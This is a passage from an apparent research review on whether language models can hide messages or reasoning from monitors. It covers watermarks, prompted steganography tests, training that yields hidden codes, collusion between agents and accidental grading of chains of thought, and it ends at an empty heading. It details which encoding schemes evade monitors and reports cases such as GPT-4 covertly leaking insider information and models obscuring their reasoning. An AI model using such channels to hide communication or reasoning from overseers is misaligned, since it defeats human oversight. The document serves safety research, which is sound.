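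A single round with two candidates shows why the frequencies stay the same. Suppose "start" has a probability of 90% and "begin" 10%. If "begin" has the higher score, it wins whenever the program draws it at least once, which is 19% of the time. If "start" has the higher score, "begin" wins only if both candidates are "begin", 1% of the time. If the scores are equal, it wins 10% of the time. The scores are equal in half of all cases, so the average is

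¼ × 19% + ¼ × 1% + ½ × 10% = 10%,

exactly what it was without the watermark. Someone with the key can still see that high-scoring words win too often.

Google tested SynthID on live traffic to its chatbot Gemini. It randomly sent equal shares of requests to watermarked and unwatermarked models and compared users' ratings across about 20 million responses. The watermarked model's thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher and its thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. In a smaller study, raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side and found no significant difference in grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

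The users were judging the answers and had not been asked to look for a pattern. The trial showed that a key holder can read a signal in text that seems no worse to users. The signal contains very little information, though. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), which announces a version of SynthID for new Claude models, says that the mark shows only that Claude was probably involved and carries no information about the user.

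Watermarks also depend on how much freedom the model has in choosing words. Anthropic expects fewer marked choices in factual passages and in code. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger models tend to be more certain of the next word, and that training on human feedback can increase that certainty. Better models may therefore leave less room for any signal in their wording.

### Searching without the key

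An outsider can look for a watermark by asking a model the same kind of question many times, because the same preceding words always produce the same preferences for the next word. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) developed tests of this kind and found them effective on seven watermarking schemes in open models.

Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tested a deployed model, Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked. The model was asked to write a sentence containing a number and then choose one of four words, such as names of fruits. A watermark should make the choice depend on the number. The published test found no watermark in any of ten configurations, although it detected SynthID in an open model with similar amounts of data. One possible reason is that SynthID skips a string of words it has already marked. If a version of SynthID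 also treats strings in the prompt as already marked, the watermark is off where the test checks for it. Desyatirikov showed this on the open model but could not tell whether Claude works that way.

In a redesigned test, Fable's choice depended on the number, while two related models without a watermark showed little sign of this. The result was still inconclusive under the rules set in advance, because Fable refused 44% of the requests and refused some numbers more than others. An open model without a watermark also showed an equally large dependence. After Anthropic later added watermarks to the two related models, one of them developed the same pattern with no refusals, which makes a watermark the more likely explanation. Desyatirikov knew the general method and could question the model thousands of times. A monitor that only reads the messages agents send would have much less information.

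### What survives editing

A watermark can survive a fair amount of editing because it repeats the same evidence throughout the text. In the method of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, changing one token also changes which tokens count as favoured at the next position, so each edit spoils up to two pieces of evidence. Suppose a passage has 200 tokens, 160 of them favoured. If someone without the key changes 40 scattered tokens, about 136 favoured ones remain and z falls from 8.5 to 5.1, still above the threshold. With 60 changes, z falls to about 3.4 and the test no longer detects the watermark.

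SynthID is more sensitive to scattered edits. In its published experiments, each token's score depends on the previous four tokens, so changing one token can spoil five scores. Changing every tenth token would spoil half of the scores, and a detector would need about four times as much text to reach the same confidence. Anthropic expects light editing to leave some of Claude's watermark in place and a complete rewrite to remove it, but gives no measured rates.

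Longer payloads are more fragile, because a system that hides several bits in every word has no repetition to help recover damaged bits. *STEAD* (2026) tested this by replacing 10% of the words with synonyms. Systems that weren't designed to tolerate edits failed almost completely. STEAD's method, which was designed to tolerate them, recovered more than 80% of the payload correctly. A sender that expects someone to edit its messages therefore has to hide less data to make room for repetition or error correction.

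### Who supplies the bias

In the generation systems and watermarks described here, software outside the model controls word choice, so the model needs no knowledge of the code. An agent that hid a message without such software would have to bias its own word choices while still writing a useful report.

Desyatirikov cites 2024 work by Gu and colleagues in which a model learned a watermark through distillation, meaning it was trained on another model's watermarked output. An engineer still designed the pattern, but the trained model could then produce it with ordinary sampling.

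## Can models hide messages when asked to?

The most direct way to test whether a language model can hide a message without outside software is to ask it to. Researchers give the sender an ordinary question, a secret phrase to hide in its answer, and usually a rule for encoding the phrase. The receiver is often another copy of the same model, and the monitor is usually a model that reads the question and the answer.

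### Early results with GPT-4

Motwani and colleagues tested six models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. GPT-4 did best, getting hidden information past an overseer about 26% of the time.

Motwani and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on some of the separate skills involved in hiding messages. Two copies that could not confer settled on the same simple code about 56% of the time, but on the same complex one only about 16%. GPT-4 could encode and decode text in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, in 92% of attempts, and in a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet, in 54%. It could encrypt a message with a key only when it had a tool for running code. The researchers concluded that monitoring and standard security measures would probably contain models of that generation, and that continued testing was critical because models were improving rapidly.

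One of their case studies left more of the decision to the model. GPT-4 acted as an investment adviser that had insider information and instructions not to share it. It refused to give advice based on that information until the prompt included shared knowledge that could serve as a codebook and that the overseer apparently lacked. Then it passed the information on. Because the prompt supplied both the means and the opportunity, this is weak evidence about what an agent would do by itself.

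### A private scratchpad and an agreed scheme

Zolkowski, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues (2025), in *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs*, asked newer models to pass short messages without a monitor noticing. The models could not do this under ordinary conditions, but they could with extra help, such as a scratchpad that the monitor did not read and a chance to coordinate on an encoding scheme.

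The scratchpad probably helps because a model writes its answer one token at a time and cannot go back to repair an early sentence. In a scratchpad, it can draft, check and rewrite. Karpov (2026), in *NEST*, a later set of tests, notes that Zolkowski and colleagues used models that do not reason before answering, so the scratchpad gave them room to reason that they otherwise lacked. Agreeing on a scheme probably helps because the models no longer have to find a shared convention, which copies of GPT-4 often failed to do.

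Many deployed models now reason before they answer, which gives them the equivalent of a scratchpad. Whether it is private depends on the operator. A company that monitors the messages between its agents but not each agent's chain of thought has unintentionally given them the advantage of a private scratchpad.

The messages were also large compared with what a colluding agent might need. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reused the same collection, which contains 412 different phrases of one to four words and at most 20 characters. A receiver that had the full list would still need up to 8.7 bits to identify the right phrase. A model that cannot hide a phrase may still be able to hide a yes or no, which takes only one bit.

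### Four choices between near-synonyms

The test closest to the "begin" and "start" code comes from Tailor and colleagues. The sender had to encode four bits in its answer to an ordinary question, each by choosing between two words of similar meaning. Both sides knew the rule. Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered all four bits from all 400 of its texts, Claude Haiku 4.5 from 99%, and GPT-5.4-mini from 76%. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters, recovered them from 7%, about what guessing would give.

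The monitor checked for unusual or suspicious content without access to the rule. It gave the text with hidden bits a higher suspicion score than an ordinary answer in only 28% of pairs for Gemini and Claude, and 36% for GPT-5.4-mini. Guessing would have given 50%, so the monitor tended to rate texts with hidden bits as less suspicious than ordinary ones.

The channel may still be detectable despite this monitor's poor result. If the pattern held, a monitor that treated the lower score as the warning sign would be right about 72% of the time for Gemini and Claude. The scores may be lower because senders who are trying to look normal write unusually plain answers. However, Tailor and colleagues did not match the ordinary answers and the senders' answers by question, so some of the difference may come from the questions. Each model also monitored its own texts, and a different monitor might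 score them differently.

Longer payloads were easier to spot. Tailor and colleagues also gave models rules that specified a code, such as binary, but not how to embed it in prose. Gemini often found a way to embed it. In 158 texts, nearly all of them Gemini's, the hidden phrase could be read from whether each word had an odd or even number of letters. One 12-character phrase took 96 words at one bit per word, and the passage is barely coherent. The monitor ranked Gemini's texts of this type above ordinary answers 98% of the time. A sender that has to encode a bit in every word can't write as normally as one hiding four bits in a whole answer.

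### When recovery is misleading

Most tests score a channel by whether the receiver returns the right phrase, so a failure does not show whether encoding or decoding went wrong. Tailor and colleagues wrote a program that checks the text itself for the phrase. Of 7,200 texts, 168 contained the phrase even though the receiver had missed it. A better receiver could have recovered the phrase from those texts, so a low recovery rate does not prove that an agent's messages hide nothing.

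A receiver may also return the right phrase without decoding every letter correctly. The researchers edited 58 texts to change one letter of the hidden phrase, turning "ocean trash" into "pcean trash", for example. Gemini returned the edited phrase only four times and the original 44 times. When edits replaced the whole phrase, it returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases, so it was reading the text, but it seems to have corrected what looked like spelling mistakes. This helps when the hidden message is in English, because the receiver can repair the sender's errors. It would not help with a password or a string of random digits, so success with phrases probably overstates how well the same pair could pass arbitrary data.

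### Hiding the reasoning itself

Encoded reasoning is harder than passing a message because the model has to work out what to hide while it is hiding it. Zolkowski and colleagues found early signs that models can do some basic encoded reasoning on a simple problem that required tracking a changing state, using either their own encoding schemes or ones they were given. However, the models could rarely hide this reasoning inside another task well enough to fool a monitor.

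Karpov tested the combination more strictly. The model had to answer an everyday question while solving an unrelated problem, such as a sum, an equation or a maze, and hide its working for that problem in the first letters of its sentences. Karpov chose this letter code after trying five ways of hiding digits. Extra spaces and invisible characters failed with every model.

The tests measured several things separately:

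- **Fidelity** is how closely the hidden text matches the intended text. It equals 1 − *d*/*n*, with a minimum of zero, where *d* is the number of single-character corrections needed and *n* is the length of the intended text. Two wrong digits out of eight give 0.75.
- **Hidden-task accuracy** is how often the model solves the secret problem.
- **Monitor evasion** is how often Claude Sonnet 4.6, which saw only the question and answer, failed to notice anything hidden.
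- **Refusal** is a judgement by another model, which had the encoding instructions, on whether the sender declined or actually tried.

A correct and unnoticed answer doesn't show that the hidden reasoning was useful, because the model might have solved the problem without it. Karpov therefore used problems that each model could usually solve with visible reasoning but not by answering immediately. A hidden solution counted only if the model failed the same problem after writing 400 full stops. The full stops contain no reasoning, but a model does some computation for every token it writes, and the extra computation can sometimes help.

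By this standard, the five models tested, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, almost always failed. Across 18 combinations of model and problem type, the success rate never exceeded 11%, and in most it was zero. Karpov also compared hidden reasoning with full stops on the same problems. For Opus 4.6, only one of the two worked in 128 cases, and it was the full stops every time. For GPT-5.4-mini the count was much closer, at 14 to 11. The comparison somewhat favours the full stops, because they only had to lead to a right answer, while the hidden reasoning also had to stay hidden. But even on the more lenient reading, there is no sign that the hidden text helped.

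### Counting in code

Karpov ran a second experiment without the problem-solving to find out which part of the task was too hard. Each of 34 models received a number sequence, such as 12, 15, 18, 21, and had to spell it out through the first letters of its sentences. Claude Opus 4.5 did best. With four digits to hide, it got 92% of the numbers right and the whole sequence right 54% of the time. With 50 digits, it got only 12% of the numbers right. It got sequences of eight single digits right every time.

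The perfect score shows careful control of wording, but not an ability to hide much information. Only three rising sequences of eight single digits have equal steps, those starting at 0, 1 and 2, so a receiver that knew the format would learn at most 1.6 bits from one. Hiding eight unrelated digits would be harder.

The monitor nearly always missed these texts. It flagged about 1% of Opus 4.5's single-digit answers, and no more than 12% in any group from the three leading models that Karpov examined. But in the reasoning experiment, the monitor mostly caught the models that solved the hidden problem. The models could therefore encode a known sequence and evade this monitor, but they couldn't calculate at the same time.

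Newer models were often better at counting. Average accuracy rose from 43% for Claude Opus 4 to 55% for Opus 4.5, and from 9% for Claude Haiku 3 to 20% for Haiku 4.5. Karpov concludes that agents do not yet need monitoring for steganographic reasoning that a prompt elicits, but that testing should continue because scores are rising. The first version of the work, from February 2026, did not limit the conclusion about monitoring to prompting. The narrower wording is easier to defend because the experiments did not involve training. That conclusion also covers only reasoning, and the counting results are not as reassuring about short messages.

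### Do copies of a model share a private code?

If two copies of a model can use their shared weights as a key, each copy should read the other's hidden messages better than a different model can.

In one experiment, researchers gave OpenAI's o3-mini a short message and a list of numbers to use as a key, and let it choose how to encode the message. Models from the DeepSeek and Gemini families read the results as well as another o3-mini did. The researchers then asked models to invent their own keys by naming a bird species in Latin. GPT-4.1 correctly read about half of the messages it had encoded, while other models did worse. Other models became completely unable to read its messages only after the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on text that mentioned one particular species, which made it favour that key.

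The same researchers asked o3-mini to hide a message in ordinary prose. It always tried, but it often ignored the key, so having the key gave a reader no advantage. It also made arithmetic mistakes in its ciphers, which a tool for running code would probably prevent.

Tailor and colleagues' results are similar when the code is explicit. On 45 texts by Claude Haiku 4.5 that followed the rule, GPT-5.4-mini recovered 43 phrases and Claude itself recovered 41. The odd-and-even texts are an exception. Gemini read 157 of 158, GPT-5.4-mini read 19 and Claude read one. Gemini's success may reflect a shared habit of interpreting the rule, greater skill at counting letters, or both.

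### Messages in pictures

The text experiments above did not include the strongest models of late 2026, but an October 2026 experiment with pictures did. In *How does Fable 5.1 hide messages in images?*, Kezin, 13ryanC and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 to hide 50 short messages in drawings without telling it how. In 33 drawings, Fable represented letters by the heights of similar objects, most often buildings in a city at night. New sessions of Fable then tried to read the finished images without a scheme agreed in advance.

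Dellinger (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI Hid a Secret Message in the Stars* that Fable recovered 39 of the 50 messages and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra recovered 44. The gap of five could be chance, but there is no sign that Fable was using a code only it could read. The researchers also made the task easier by telling both models to look for a message and letting them analyse the images with Python. Dellinger describes a user who needed quite leading prompts to get either model to find the message in one of the pictures.

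The result for images does not transfer directly to prose. Fable draws by writing code that sets the exact position and size of every object, so it can place 40 stars at almost any height without spoiling a night sky, but a writer who needs a particular letter at 40 points in a paragraph has to reword sentences to fit them in. The finding that a receiver can work out an unfamiliar scheme with no prior agreement is more relevant to text. It also means the sender's secrecy is limited, because a monitor that knows to look can work out the scheme too.

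### Ability, inclination and refusals

A model that fails a prompted test might have succeeded with clearer instructions, so failure is weaker evidence about its ability than success. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 read five of 72 difficult texts under the original instructions, but 57 after Tailor and colleagues explained where the hidden symbols began and ended and how to extract them. The scores are therefore best treated as a lower bound on ability in the tested conditions.

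In these tests, the researchers supply much of what a hidden channel needs. They tell the sender to hide something, usually give both sides a rule, and tell the receiver to expect a message. Gemini's perfect score with four word choices is therefore weak evidence of how likely two copies of Gemini are to start using such a code on their own. Dineen and colleagues gave agents no code and didn't ask them to hide anything, but some still developed a channel over repeated rounds.

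Obeying a researcher's request to hide a phrase doesn't show that a model is inclined to deceive anyone. Refusals are also hard to interpret. Suppose one model refuses half of all requests and succeeds in 80% of the rest, while another always tries and succeeds 40% of the time. Both score 40% if refusals count as failures, but the first is much better at hiding messages. It might hide them if it had a reason other than an openly suspicious request.

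Refusals affect Karpov's comparison of model generations. GPT-4.1 scored higher at counting than the newer GPT-5 models, which refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 refused at the screening stage and returned empty answers, so it never reached the reasoning problems. Karpov also excluded any model whose private reasoning could not be turned off, which ruled out the Gemini models. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most successful sender in Tailor and colleagues' tests.

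An explicit refusal may not mean that the text contains no hidden message. In six of 644 trials, GPT-5.2 declined to hide anything and then produced an answer containing part of the code. Some of these matches could be accidental, since a sentence has about a 6% chance of starting with the right letter anyway.

In the reasoning problems, Karpov also tried only codes based on first letters and did not search for schemes that might suit a model better. Training could produce such a scheme without anyone describing it, and Karpov says that fine-tuning, especially by reinforcement learning, would give stronger evidence.

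## Can training produce hidden codes?

A model can learn a code through two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, it trains on prepared examples, so it learns a code only if the examples contain one. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own text, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. It can therefore learn a code that nobody designed if it happens to try one that raises its score. This means reinforcement learning experiments come closer to showing what might arise by accident than fine-tuning experiments, which show what a model can learn.

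### Eighteen opening sentences

Roger and Greenblatt taught a small code to GPT-3.5-Turbo in 2023. The model had to answer political questions in the way that would please a particular user, whose politics it could only infer from a short biography. The biography gave the user's year of birth and whether they liked the president elected when they were a certain age. For example, someone born in 1950 who liked the president elected when they were 22 liked Richard Nixon and is probably conservative. After training on 2,000 examples, GPT-3.5-Turbo could work this out if it wrote out the steps, but still couldn't if it had to answer immediately.

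The researchers then replaced the written steps with a code that gave each of the 18 presidential elections in the biographies, from 1952 to 2020, its own opening sentence. The model learned to begin with the sentence for the right election and then give the answer that election implied. The choice of sentence carries log<sub>2</sub> 18 ≈ 4.2 bits, but a reader sees only a bland introduction.

Across six runs, models trained on this code matched the user's politics significantly more often than models that answered directly (p < 0.03). An opening sentence also gives a model extra tokens in which to compute, so Roger and Greenblatt trained a control model to start with one of the same 18 sentences chosen at random. It did no better than a model that answered directly, which means the gain came from the code. In two of the six runs, however, the model never learned to use the 18-entry code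 accurately, even with 2,000 worked examples.

### Which codes a model can learn

*StegoBench* (2026) tests a much wider range of codes by fine-tuning models on 18 published ways of hiding messages in text, from swapping synonyms to rearranging sentences. Fine-tuning worked when the code consisted of local choices between words. With two synonym schemes, the models got between 0.2% and 3.2% of the hidden bits wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. If the errors are independent, a four-bit message would arrive intact at least 88% of the time. An 80-bit password would arrive intact 85% of the time at the lowest error rate and 7% at the highest.

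Codes that depend on sentence structure, or on matching a whole probability distribution, were far less reliable, and several of the schemes that generate text from scratch collapsed during training. This helps monitors a little, because the proofs of perfect security apply to codes that match the distribution, while the codes that models learn most easily are more likely to leave a statistical trace. Larger models had no consistent advantage, so a developer can't assume that a small model is incapable of learning a hidden code.

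*LLMs have the capacity for self imposed steganography* describes a model that learned to watermark its own text. Its word choices encoded one bit, which depended on its system prompt (the standing instructions an operator gives it). The experimenter says future work should remove the various aids the model had during the test.

*Language Models can Learn High-Capacity Secure Steganography* describes a more ambitious design that comes close to the theoretical ideal. It adds a few layers to a language model whose own weights stay fixed, and trains them to approximate a minimum entropy coupling. The trained system hides random 128-bit strings at about 1.8 bits per token, so one string takes about 70 tokens. About 13% of the bits come out wrong, and correcting those errors would use up more than half of the capacity. A classifier that reads only the text ranks a text with a hidden string above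 an ordinary one 62% of the time. A classifier that also sees the model's output probabilities does so essentially every time. This system was built specifically to hide messages, so it shows what a trained network can do but is little evidence of what ordinary training would produce.

### Rewarding the message itself

Karpov, Adeleke and colleagues (2025), in *The Steganographic Potentials of Language Models*, used reinforcement learning to test whether models could develop a code without examples. One model turned a payload into text, another tried to recover it, and training rewarded accurate recovery. Open models reached up to 60% accuracy with four-bit payloads, compared with about 6% for guessing. The researchers also tested models without this training, and describe the abilities they found overall as rudimentary. Models hid information much better when told explicitly how to do it.

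The models found the code themselves here, but they were rewarded for having one. The more worrying case is a code that training produces as a side effect because it helps with some other task.

### When certain words cost points

Skaf, Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, created such a case by penalising certain words in a model's reasoning. In outline, the score was

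reward = points for a correct answer − penalty for forbidden strings.

The model needed its written reasoning to get the answer right, and the forbidden strings were the ones it would normally use. A simple program searched the reasoning for these strings. The prompt contained no instruction to hide anything.

The first task was multiplication, using Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model. When the researchers banned the asterisk, the model switched to "times". When they banned seven strings, including "times", it used a typesetting command for a multiplication dot. They then banned about 70 symbols and synonyms, and it used a Unicode character that looks like an asterisk but was not on the list. These substitutions got past the program, but a person could still follow the calculation.

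The second task required something closer to a real convention. The same model had to name the final side of a coin, given the starting side and whether each later flip landed on the same side as the one before. When "Heads", "Tails" and their abbreviations were banned, it learned to write "R" and "L" instead in one run, and "S" and "D" or "P" and "D" in others. None of these pairs has an obvious connection to heads or tails.

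To test whether the model was using the letters, Skaf and colleagues wrote the start of its reasoning and always entered the same letter for the first flip. That letter is wrong about half the time. If the model relies on it, the mistake carries through every later flip, and accuracy should fall to about 50%. On 320 problems, accuracy fell from 98% to 56% with one letter and 55% with the other. It stayed at 98% when the researchers inserted the same opening without a letter. The model was therefore using the letters to keep track of the coin, as it had used "Heads" and "Tails" before.

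Reinforcement learning did not reliably produce this code. Only one of three runs in the final experiment succeeded, even though the researchers let the model learn the task before introducing the penalties in stages. They also penalised very short responses so that the model couldn't avoid the forbidden words by writing almost nothing. The model learned faster and more reliably when the prompt suggested a code, or when the researchers added ready-made coded solutions to the training batches. The main obstacle seems to have been discovering a code rather than using one.

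In the third task, a model with seven billion parameters answered questions about what characters in a story knew or believed, and lost points for writing certain names. It began to replace those names with initials, nicknames and other substitutes, and did the same with names that training had never penalised. A penalty on a fixed list of words can therefore teach a model to avoid words that are not on the list. The evidence that the model relied on these substitutes is weaker, because Skaf and colleagues ran the test with inserted text only on the coin problems. The model could also do the story task fairly well before training.

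In an early version of the third task, a formatting instruction accidentally suggested a code. The prompt asked for final answers in lower case, and the model started writing characters' names in lower case too, so the search for the capitalised names missed them. The researchers removed the instruction from later prompts because they wanted to study codes that came from the reward alone. But in practice, agents' prompts are full of formatting instructions, and any of them might suggest a code in the same way.

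Skaf and colleagues call the learned reasoning steganographic because their monitor, which was only a string search, could not detect it. A person reading a list of coin flips would quickly guess what "R" and "L" stood for, so the result is closer to visible jargon than to a message hidden in ordinary prose.

### Two models and a forbidden fact

In the experiment most relevant to collusion, Mathew, Matthews and colleagues (2025) report that hidden communication can arise from a badly specified reward (*Hidden in Plain Text*). *Emergence of Steganography Between Large Language Models*, an earlier account of the work, describes the task. One model summarises job applicants' cover letters and another decides whom to hire. The summarising model also knows a sensitive fact about each applicant that has correlated with being a good candidate in the past. It must not pass this fact on, but the two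 models score better if their hiring decisions match the past pattern.

A hypothetical example shows how strong the incentive can be. Suppose half of the applicants have the sensitive trait, 70% of those with it and 30% of those without it are good candidates, and the letters contain nothing else useful. Without information about the trait, a hiring model will be right half the time. If each letter conveys one bit showing whether the applicant has the trait, the model will be right 70% of the time. The rule against sharing the trait therefore lowers the pair's accuracy by 20 percentage points.

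Mathew and colleagues tested two learning methods. The first was ordinary reinforcement learning, which changes a model's weights. In the second, the weights stay fixed and the model adjusts its behavior using feedback from earlier attempts. Hidden communication emerged under both methods, although the prompts contained no instruction to hide anything. The usual countermeasures, including paraphrasing, only partly stopped it.

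Training could plausibly build such a channel from very small beginnings. The summarising model might happen to use a warm phrase slightly more often for applicants with the trait. If the hiring model tends to prefer summaries with that phrase, the pair scores a little better, and training strengthens both habits. The models never have to discuss a code, and they may not even need to invent one, because a hiring model is likely to treat an enthusiastic summary as a recommendation from the start. What looks like a private convention would then be partly an ordinary use of tone, and a fresh copy of the hiring model might respond to it too.

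This experiment has most of what a hidden channel needs: two models, text with an ordinary purpose, and a motive that comes from the task. But the researchers chose a setting where one forbidden bit was valuable and the sender already had it. In a less convenient setting, an agent would have to work out which fact was worth sending.

### Does one ability imply the other?

Skaf and colleagues studied encoded reasoning, while Mathew and colleagues studied messages from one model to another. Anwar and colleagues treat the two topics as related but distinct.

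Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, compared the two directly. In the messaging task, a model had to hide a given series of values in its answer to an unrelated question. In the hidden reasoning task, it had to work out each value from the one before and hide the results as it went. A third task, reasoning in a visible code with no ordinary answer around it, tested whether the computation alone was the problem. (Schulz and colleagues use "encoded reasoning" for this visible version and "steganographic reasoning" for the hidden one.)

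With reinforcement learning, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, learned the visible code almost immediately and hidden messaging within about 100 training steps, reaching nearly perfect accuracy on both. Hidden reasoning was stuck at 69% after 760 steps, on a task with five yes-or-no values. The model got the first value right and was close to guessing from the third onward. A model that got the first two right and guessed the other three would average (2 + 3 × ½)/5 = 70%, close to the observed 69%. Qwen was probably working out the first values internally and then writing them down, which is hidden messaging rather than hidden reasoning.

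Fine-tuning removes the need to discover the behavior, because the examples already contain it. Hidden reasoning still took much longer to learn. On a task that involved keeping a running total, the models needed the following numbers of training steps to reach 95% accuracy:

| Model | Hidden messaging | Hidden reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 |
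| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | Not reached in 10,000 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | Not reached in 21,000 |
| Inkling | 1,000 | Not reached in 2,000 |

All of the models learned the visible code within 200 steps. Schulz and colleagues suggest that the difficulty is having to read the last hidden value, compute the next one, encode it and continue a sensible answer about something else, all at once for each token. They did not test this explanation directly, but it fits the finding that models could do each half of the job separately.

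It also fits the one task on which hidden reasoning came easily. In a knapsack problem, the model must find the best set of items to pack within a weight limit, and it tries several combinations as it works. Which combinations it tries is largely arbitrary, so those choices can carry a code without making the answer harder to write. GPT-5.5 was the only one of nine models that could do this from instructions and examples alone. It solved 92% of the hidden problems, compared with 46% when it answered without any reasoning. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B learned to do it perfectly within about 20 steps of reinforcement learning.

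That training rewarded every correctly hidden value, which is much more help than a model would normally get. When Schulz and colleagues rewarded only the final answer, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B remained at chance. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B reached 100% by step 30, and it started using the code for its intermediate results without being rewarded for doing so. The model did not invent the code, which the prompt had described, but it did learn to keep a useful hidden record of its work.

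The experiments with two models are therefore poor evidence that a model can hide its reasoning. Mathew and colleagues' summarising model only had to convey a fact it had been given, which is the easier skill. Schulz and colleagues regard the gap as reassuring for people who monitor chains of thought, but the results are less reassuring for people who monitor messages between agents, because a model learned hidden messaging within a hundred training steps once it had a code and a reward. Most of the codes in these experiments used formatting, such as spacing or bold type, because a program had to be able to insert them into any text. The results for word choice could differ, though *StegoBench* suggests that synonym codes are also quite easy to learn.

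Encoded reasoning is also limited as evidence about collusion, because a single training run shapes both how the code is written and how it is read. In the coin problems, different runs produced different letters. Two copies of one trained model would share any code that run had produced, but models from separate runs might not be able to decode each other's messages. An operator who builds a team of agents from copies of one model may therefore unknowingly give them a shared code.

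### Was the incentive built in?

An obvious objection to these experiments is that the researchers created the incentive. Skaf and colleagues banned the words that the model needed and stopped it from avoiding the ban by writing very little. Mathew and colleagues gave one model a valuable fact and a reason to leak it. It is not surprising that a model learns to do what raises its score, and none of these results shows how often ordinary training creates the same conditions.

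The usual reply is that ordinary training contains milder versions of the same pressures. Roger and Greenblatt pointed out in 2023 that fine-tuning rewards correct answers but may also penalise some of the steps that lead to them, because those steps make the response too long or are not what the user expected to read. A model would gain from hiding a step that improves its answer but is penalised when visible.

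Developers have also applied such pressure by mistake. OpenAI disclosed in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026) that its scoring system had seen the chain of thought during parts of training for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, against company policy. OpenAI found no clear reduction in how well monitors could use the models' reasoning, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, largely agreed in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. The affected grader had scored only 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training attempts, but Redwood warned that the total training may be so large that even this fraction is more than most experiments on the subject use.

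Anthropic made a similar mistake on a larger scale, exposing the chain of thought in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood argues that this kind of training mostly changes whether a model writes down reasoning it could do without writing. The training probably does less to improve the model's ability to do necessary reasoning where the monitor can't see it.

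Keeping the chain of thought away from the scoring system does not entirely remove the pressure on a model to obscure its reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT* (2025) describes training that penalised models only for what they wrote in their final output. In one test, Qwen3-4B could score well only by using a hint in the prompt, and lost points if its answer mentioned the hint. It learned to mention the hint much less often in its reasoning too, while still using it. This happens partly because a habit learned for answers spreads to everything the model writes. It also happens because reasoning comes before the answer, so reasoning that avoids the subject tends to lead to an answer that avoids it, and training reinforces both.

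These findings support the claim that the pressure is real, but they do not show that it leads to codes. The models in the output experiments left reasoning out or described it misleadingly, and the researchers say the models did not need to write the missing steps. Leaving reasoning out is much easier for a model to learn than a code, and it avoids the penalty just as well. A code has an advantage only when the model needs to write out its reasoning to do the task. This was the case in the coin problems, where Skaf and colleagues had also prevented the model from writing very little.

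Communication between agents meets that condition more often. A model can sometimes do a step of reasoning without writing it down, but an agent cannot use a fact that another agent leaves out of its messages unless it can learn that fact some other way. If developers train agents together, reward them for a joint result and penalise them for openly sharing a useful fact, the agents lose points by withholding the fact, and they can avoid that loss by sharing it in code. The risk depends more on how common such training is than on whether a code can emerge under it, and the experiments do not measure how common it is.

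## Do agents develop private meanings through repeated interaction?

Training can teach two models a code by rewarding its use. Deployed agents usually have fixed weights, but many keep a record of earlier exchanges and receive feedback on whether their joint work succeeded. In principle, this record and feedback are enough for ordinary messages to take on a private meaning.

The philosopher David Lewis set out the basic model, the signalling game, in *Convention* (1969). A sender knows something that a receiver doesn't. The sender chooses a signal, the receiver acts on it, and both gain if the action fits the facts. In one of Lewis's examples, Paul Revere's ride in 1775, a man in a church tower was to hang one lantern if British troops were coming by land and two if by sea, though the opposite rule would have worked just as well.

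Any such rule is stable once both sides follow it, because neither gains by changing alone. If two agents have paired four secrets with four sentences and the sender alone swaps two of the sentences, success falls from 100% to 50%. The agents don't have to agree on a pairing in advance, because feedback can be enough for them to reach one. The first time the sender has to convey secret 2, it might pick a sentence at random and the receiver might guess correctly by luck. If both repeat what worked, that sentence will mean 2 from then on.

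Agents can also settle into a pattern that conveys nothing. If the sender chooses sentences at random and the receiver always makes the same guess, neither can do better by changing its own behavior. Their accuracy can stay at 25% indefinitely, so the theory doesn't predict whether two real models will develop a code.

### Learning from right and wrong

Dineen and colleagues' game with four summaries tests this with models whose weights stay fixed. The sender had instructions to keep the secret, and the order of the summaries changed every round, so their positions could not serve as a code. After each guess, both agents learned only whether it was right. The researchers ran 15 games of 24 rounds for each of nine model pairings. Six pairings finished above chance. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in both roles, the receiver identified the secret 95% of the time.

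The agents needed feedback to improve. In a separate set of 20 Sol games, accuracy was 54% after eight rounds. The researchers then continued each game both with and without further feedback. By round 24, accuracy had risen to 88% with feedback but stayed at about 58% without it. In games where Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 sent and Sol received, the receiver reached 53% accuracy with true scores and 24% with scores drawn at random from earlier rounds.

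This kind of learning doesn't require much sophistication. If the sender never changes its code, a receiver that only crosses off wrong guesses for each sentence will average 71% after eight rounds and 99% after 24. The Sol pairs learned more slowly, probably in part because the sender was still working out its code.

When Sonnet was the receiver and Sol the sender, Sonnet made the same guess on every final check, so its accuracy stayed at exactly 25%, an uninformative pattern that the theory allows. Elsewhere, the sender was using its sentences fairly consistently before the receiver had learned to read them. Dineen and colleagues matched sentences to secrets using the last messages of each game, then applied that key to messages from round four. The key was right about 10 percentage points more often than the receiver had been in that round.

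### Meanings that both sides expect

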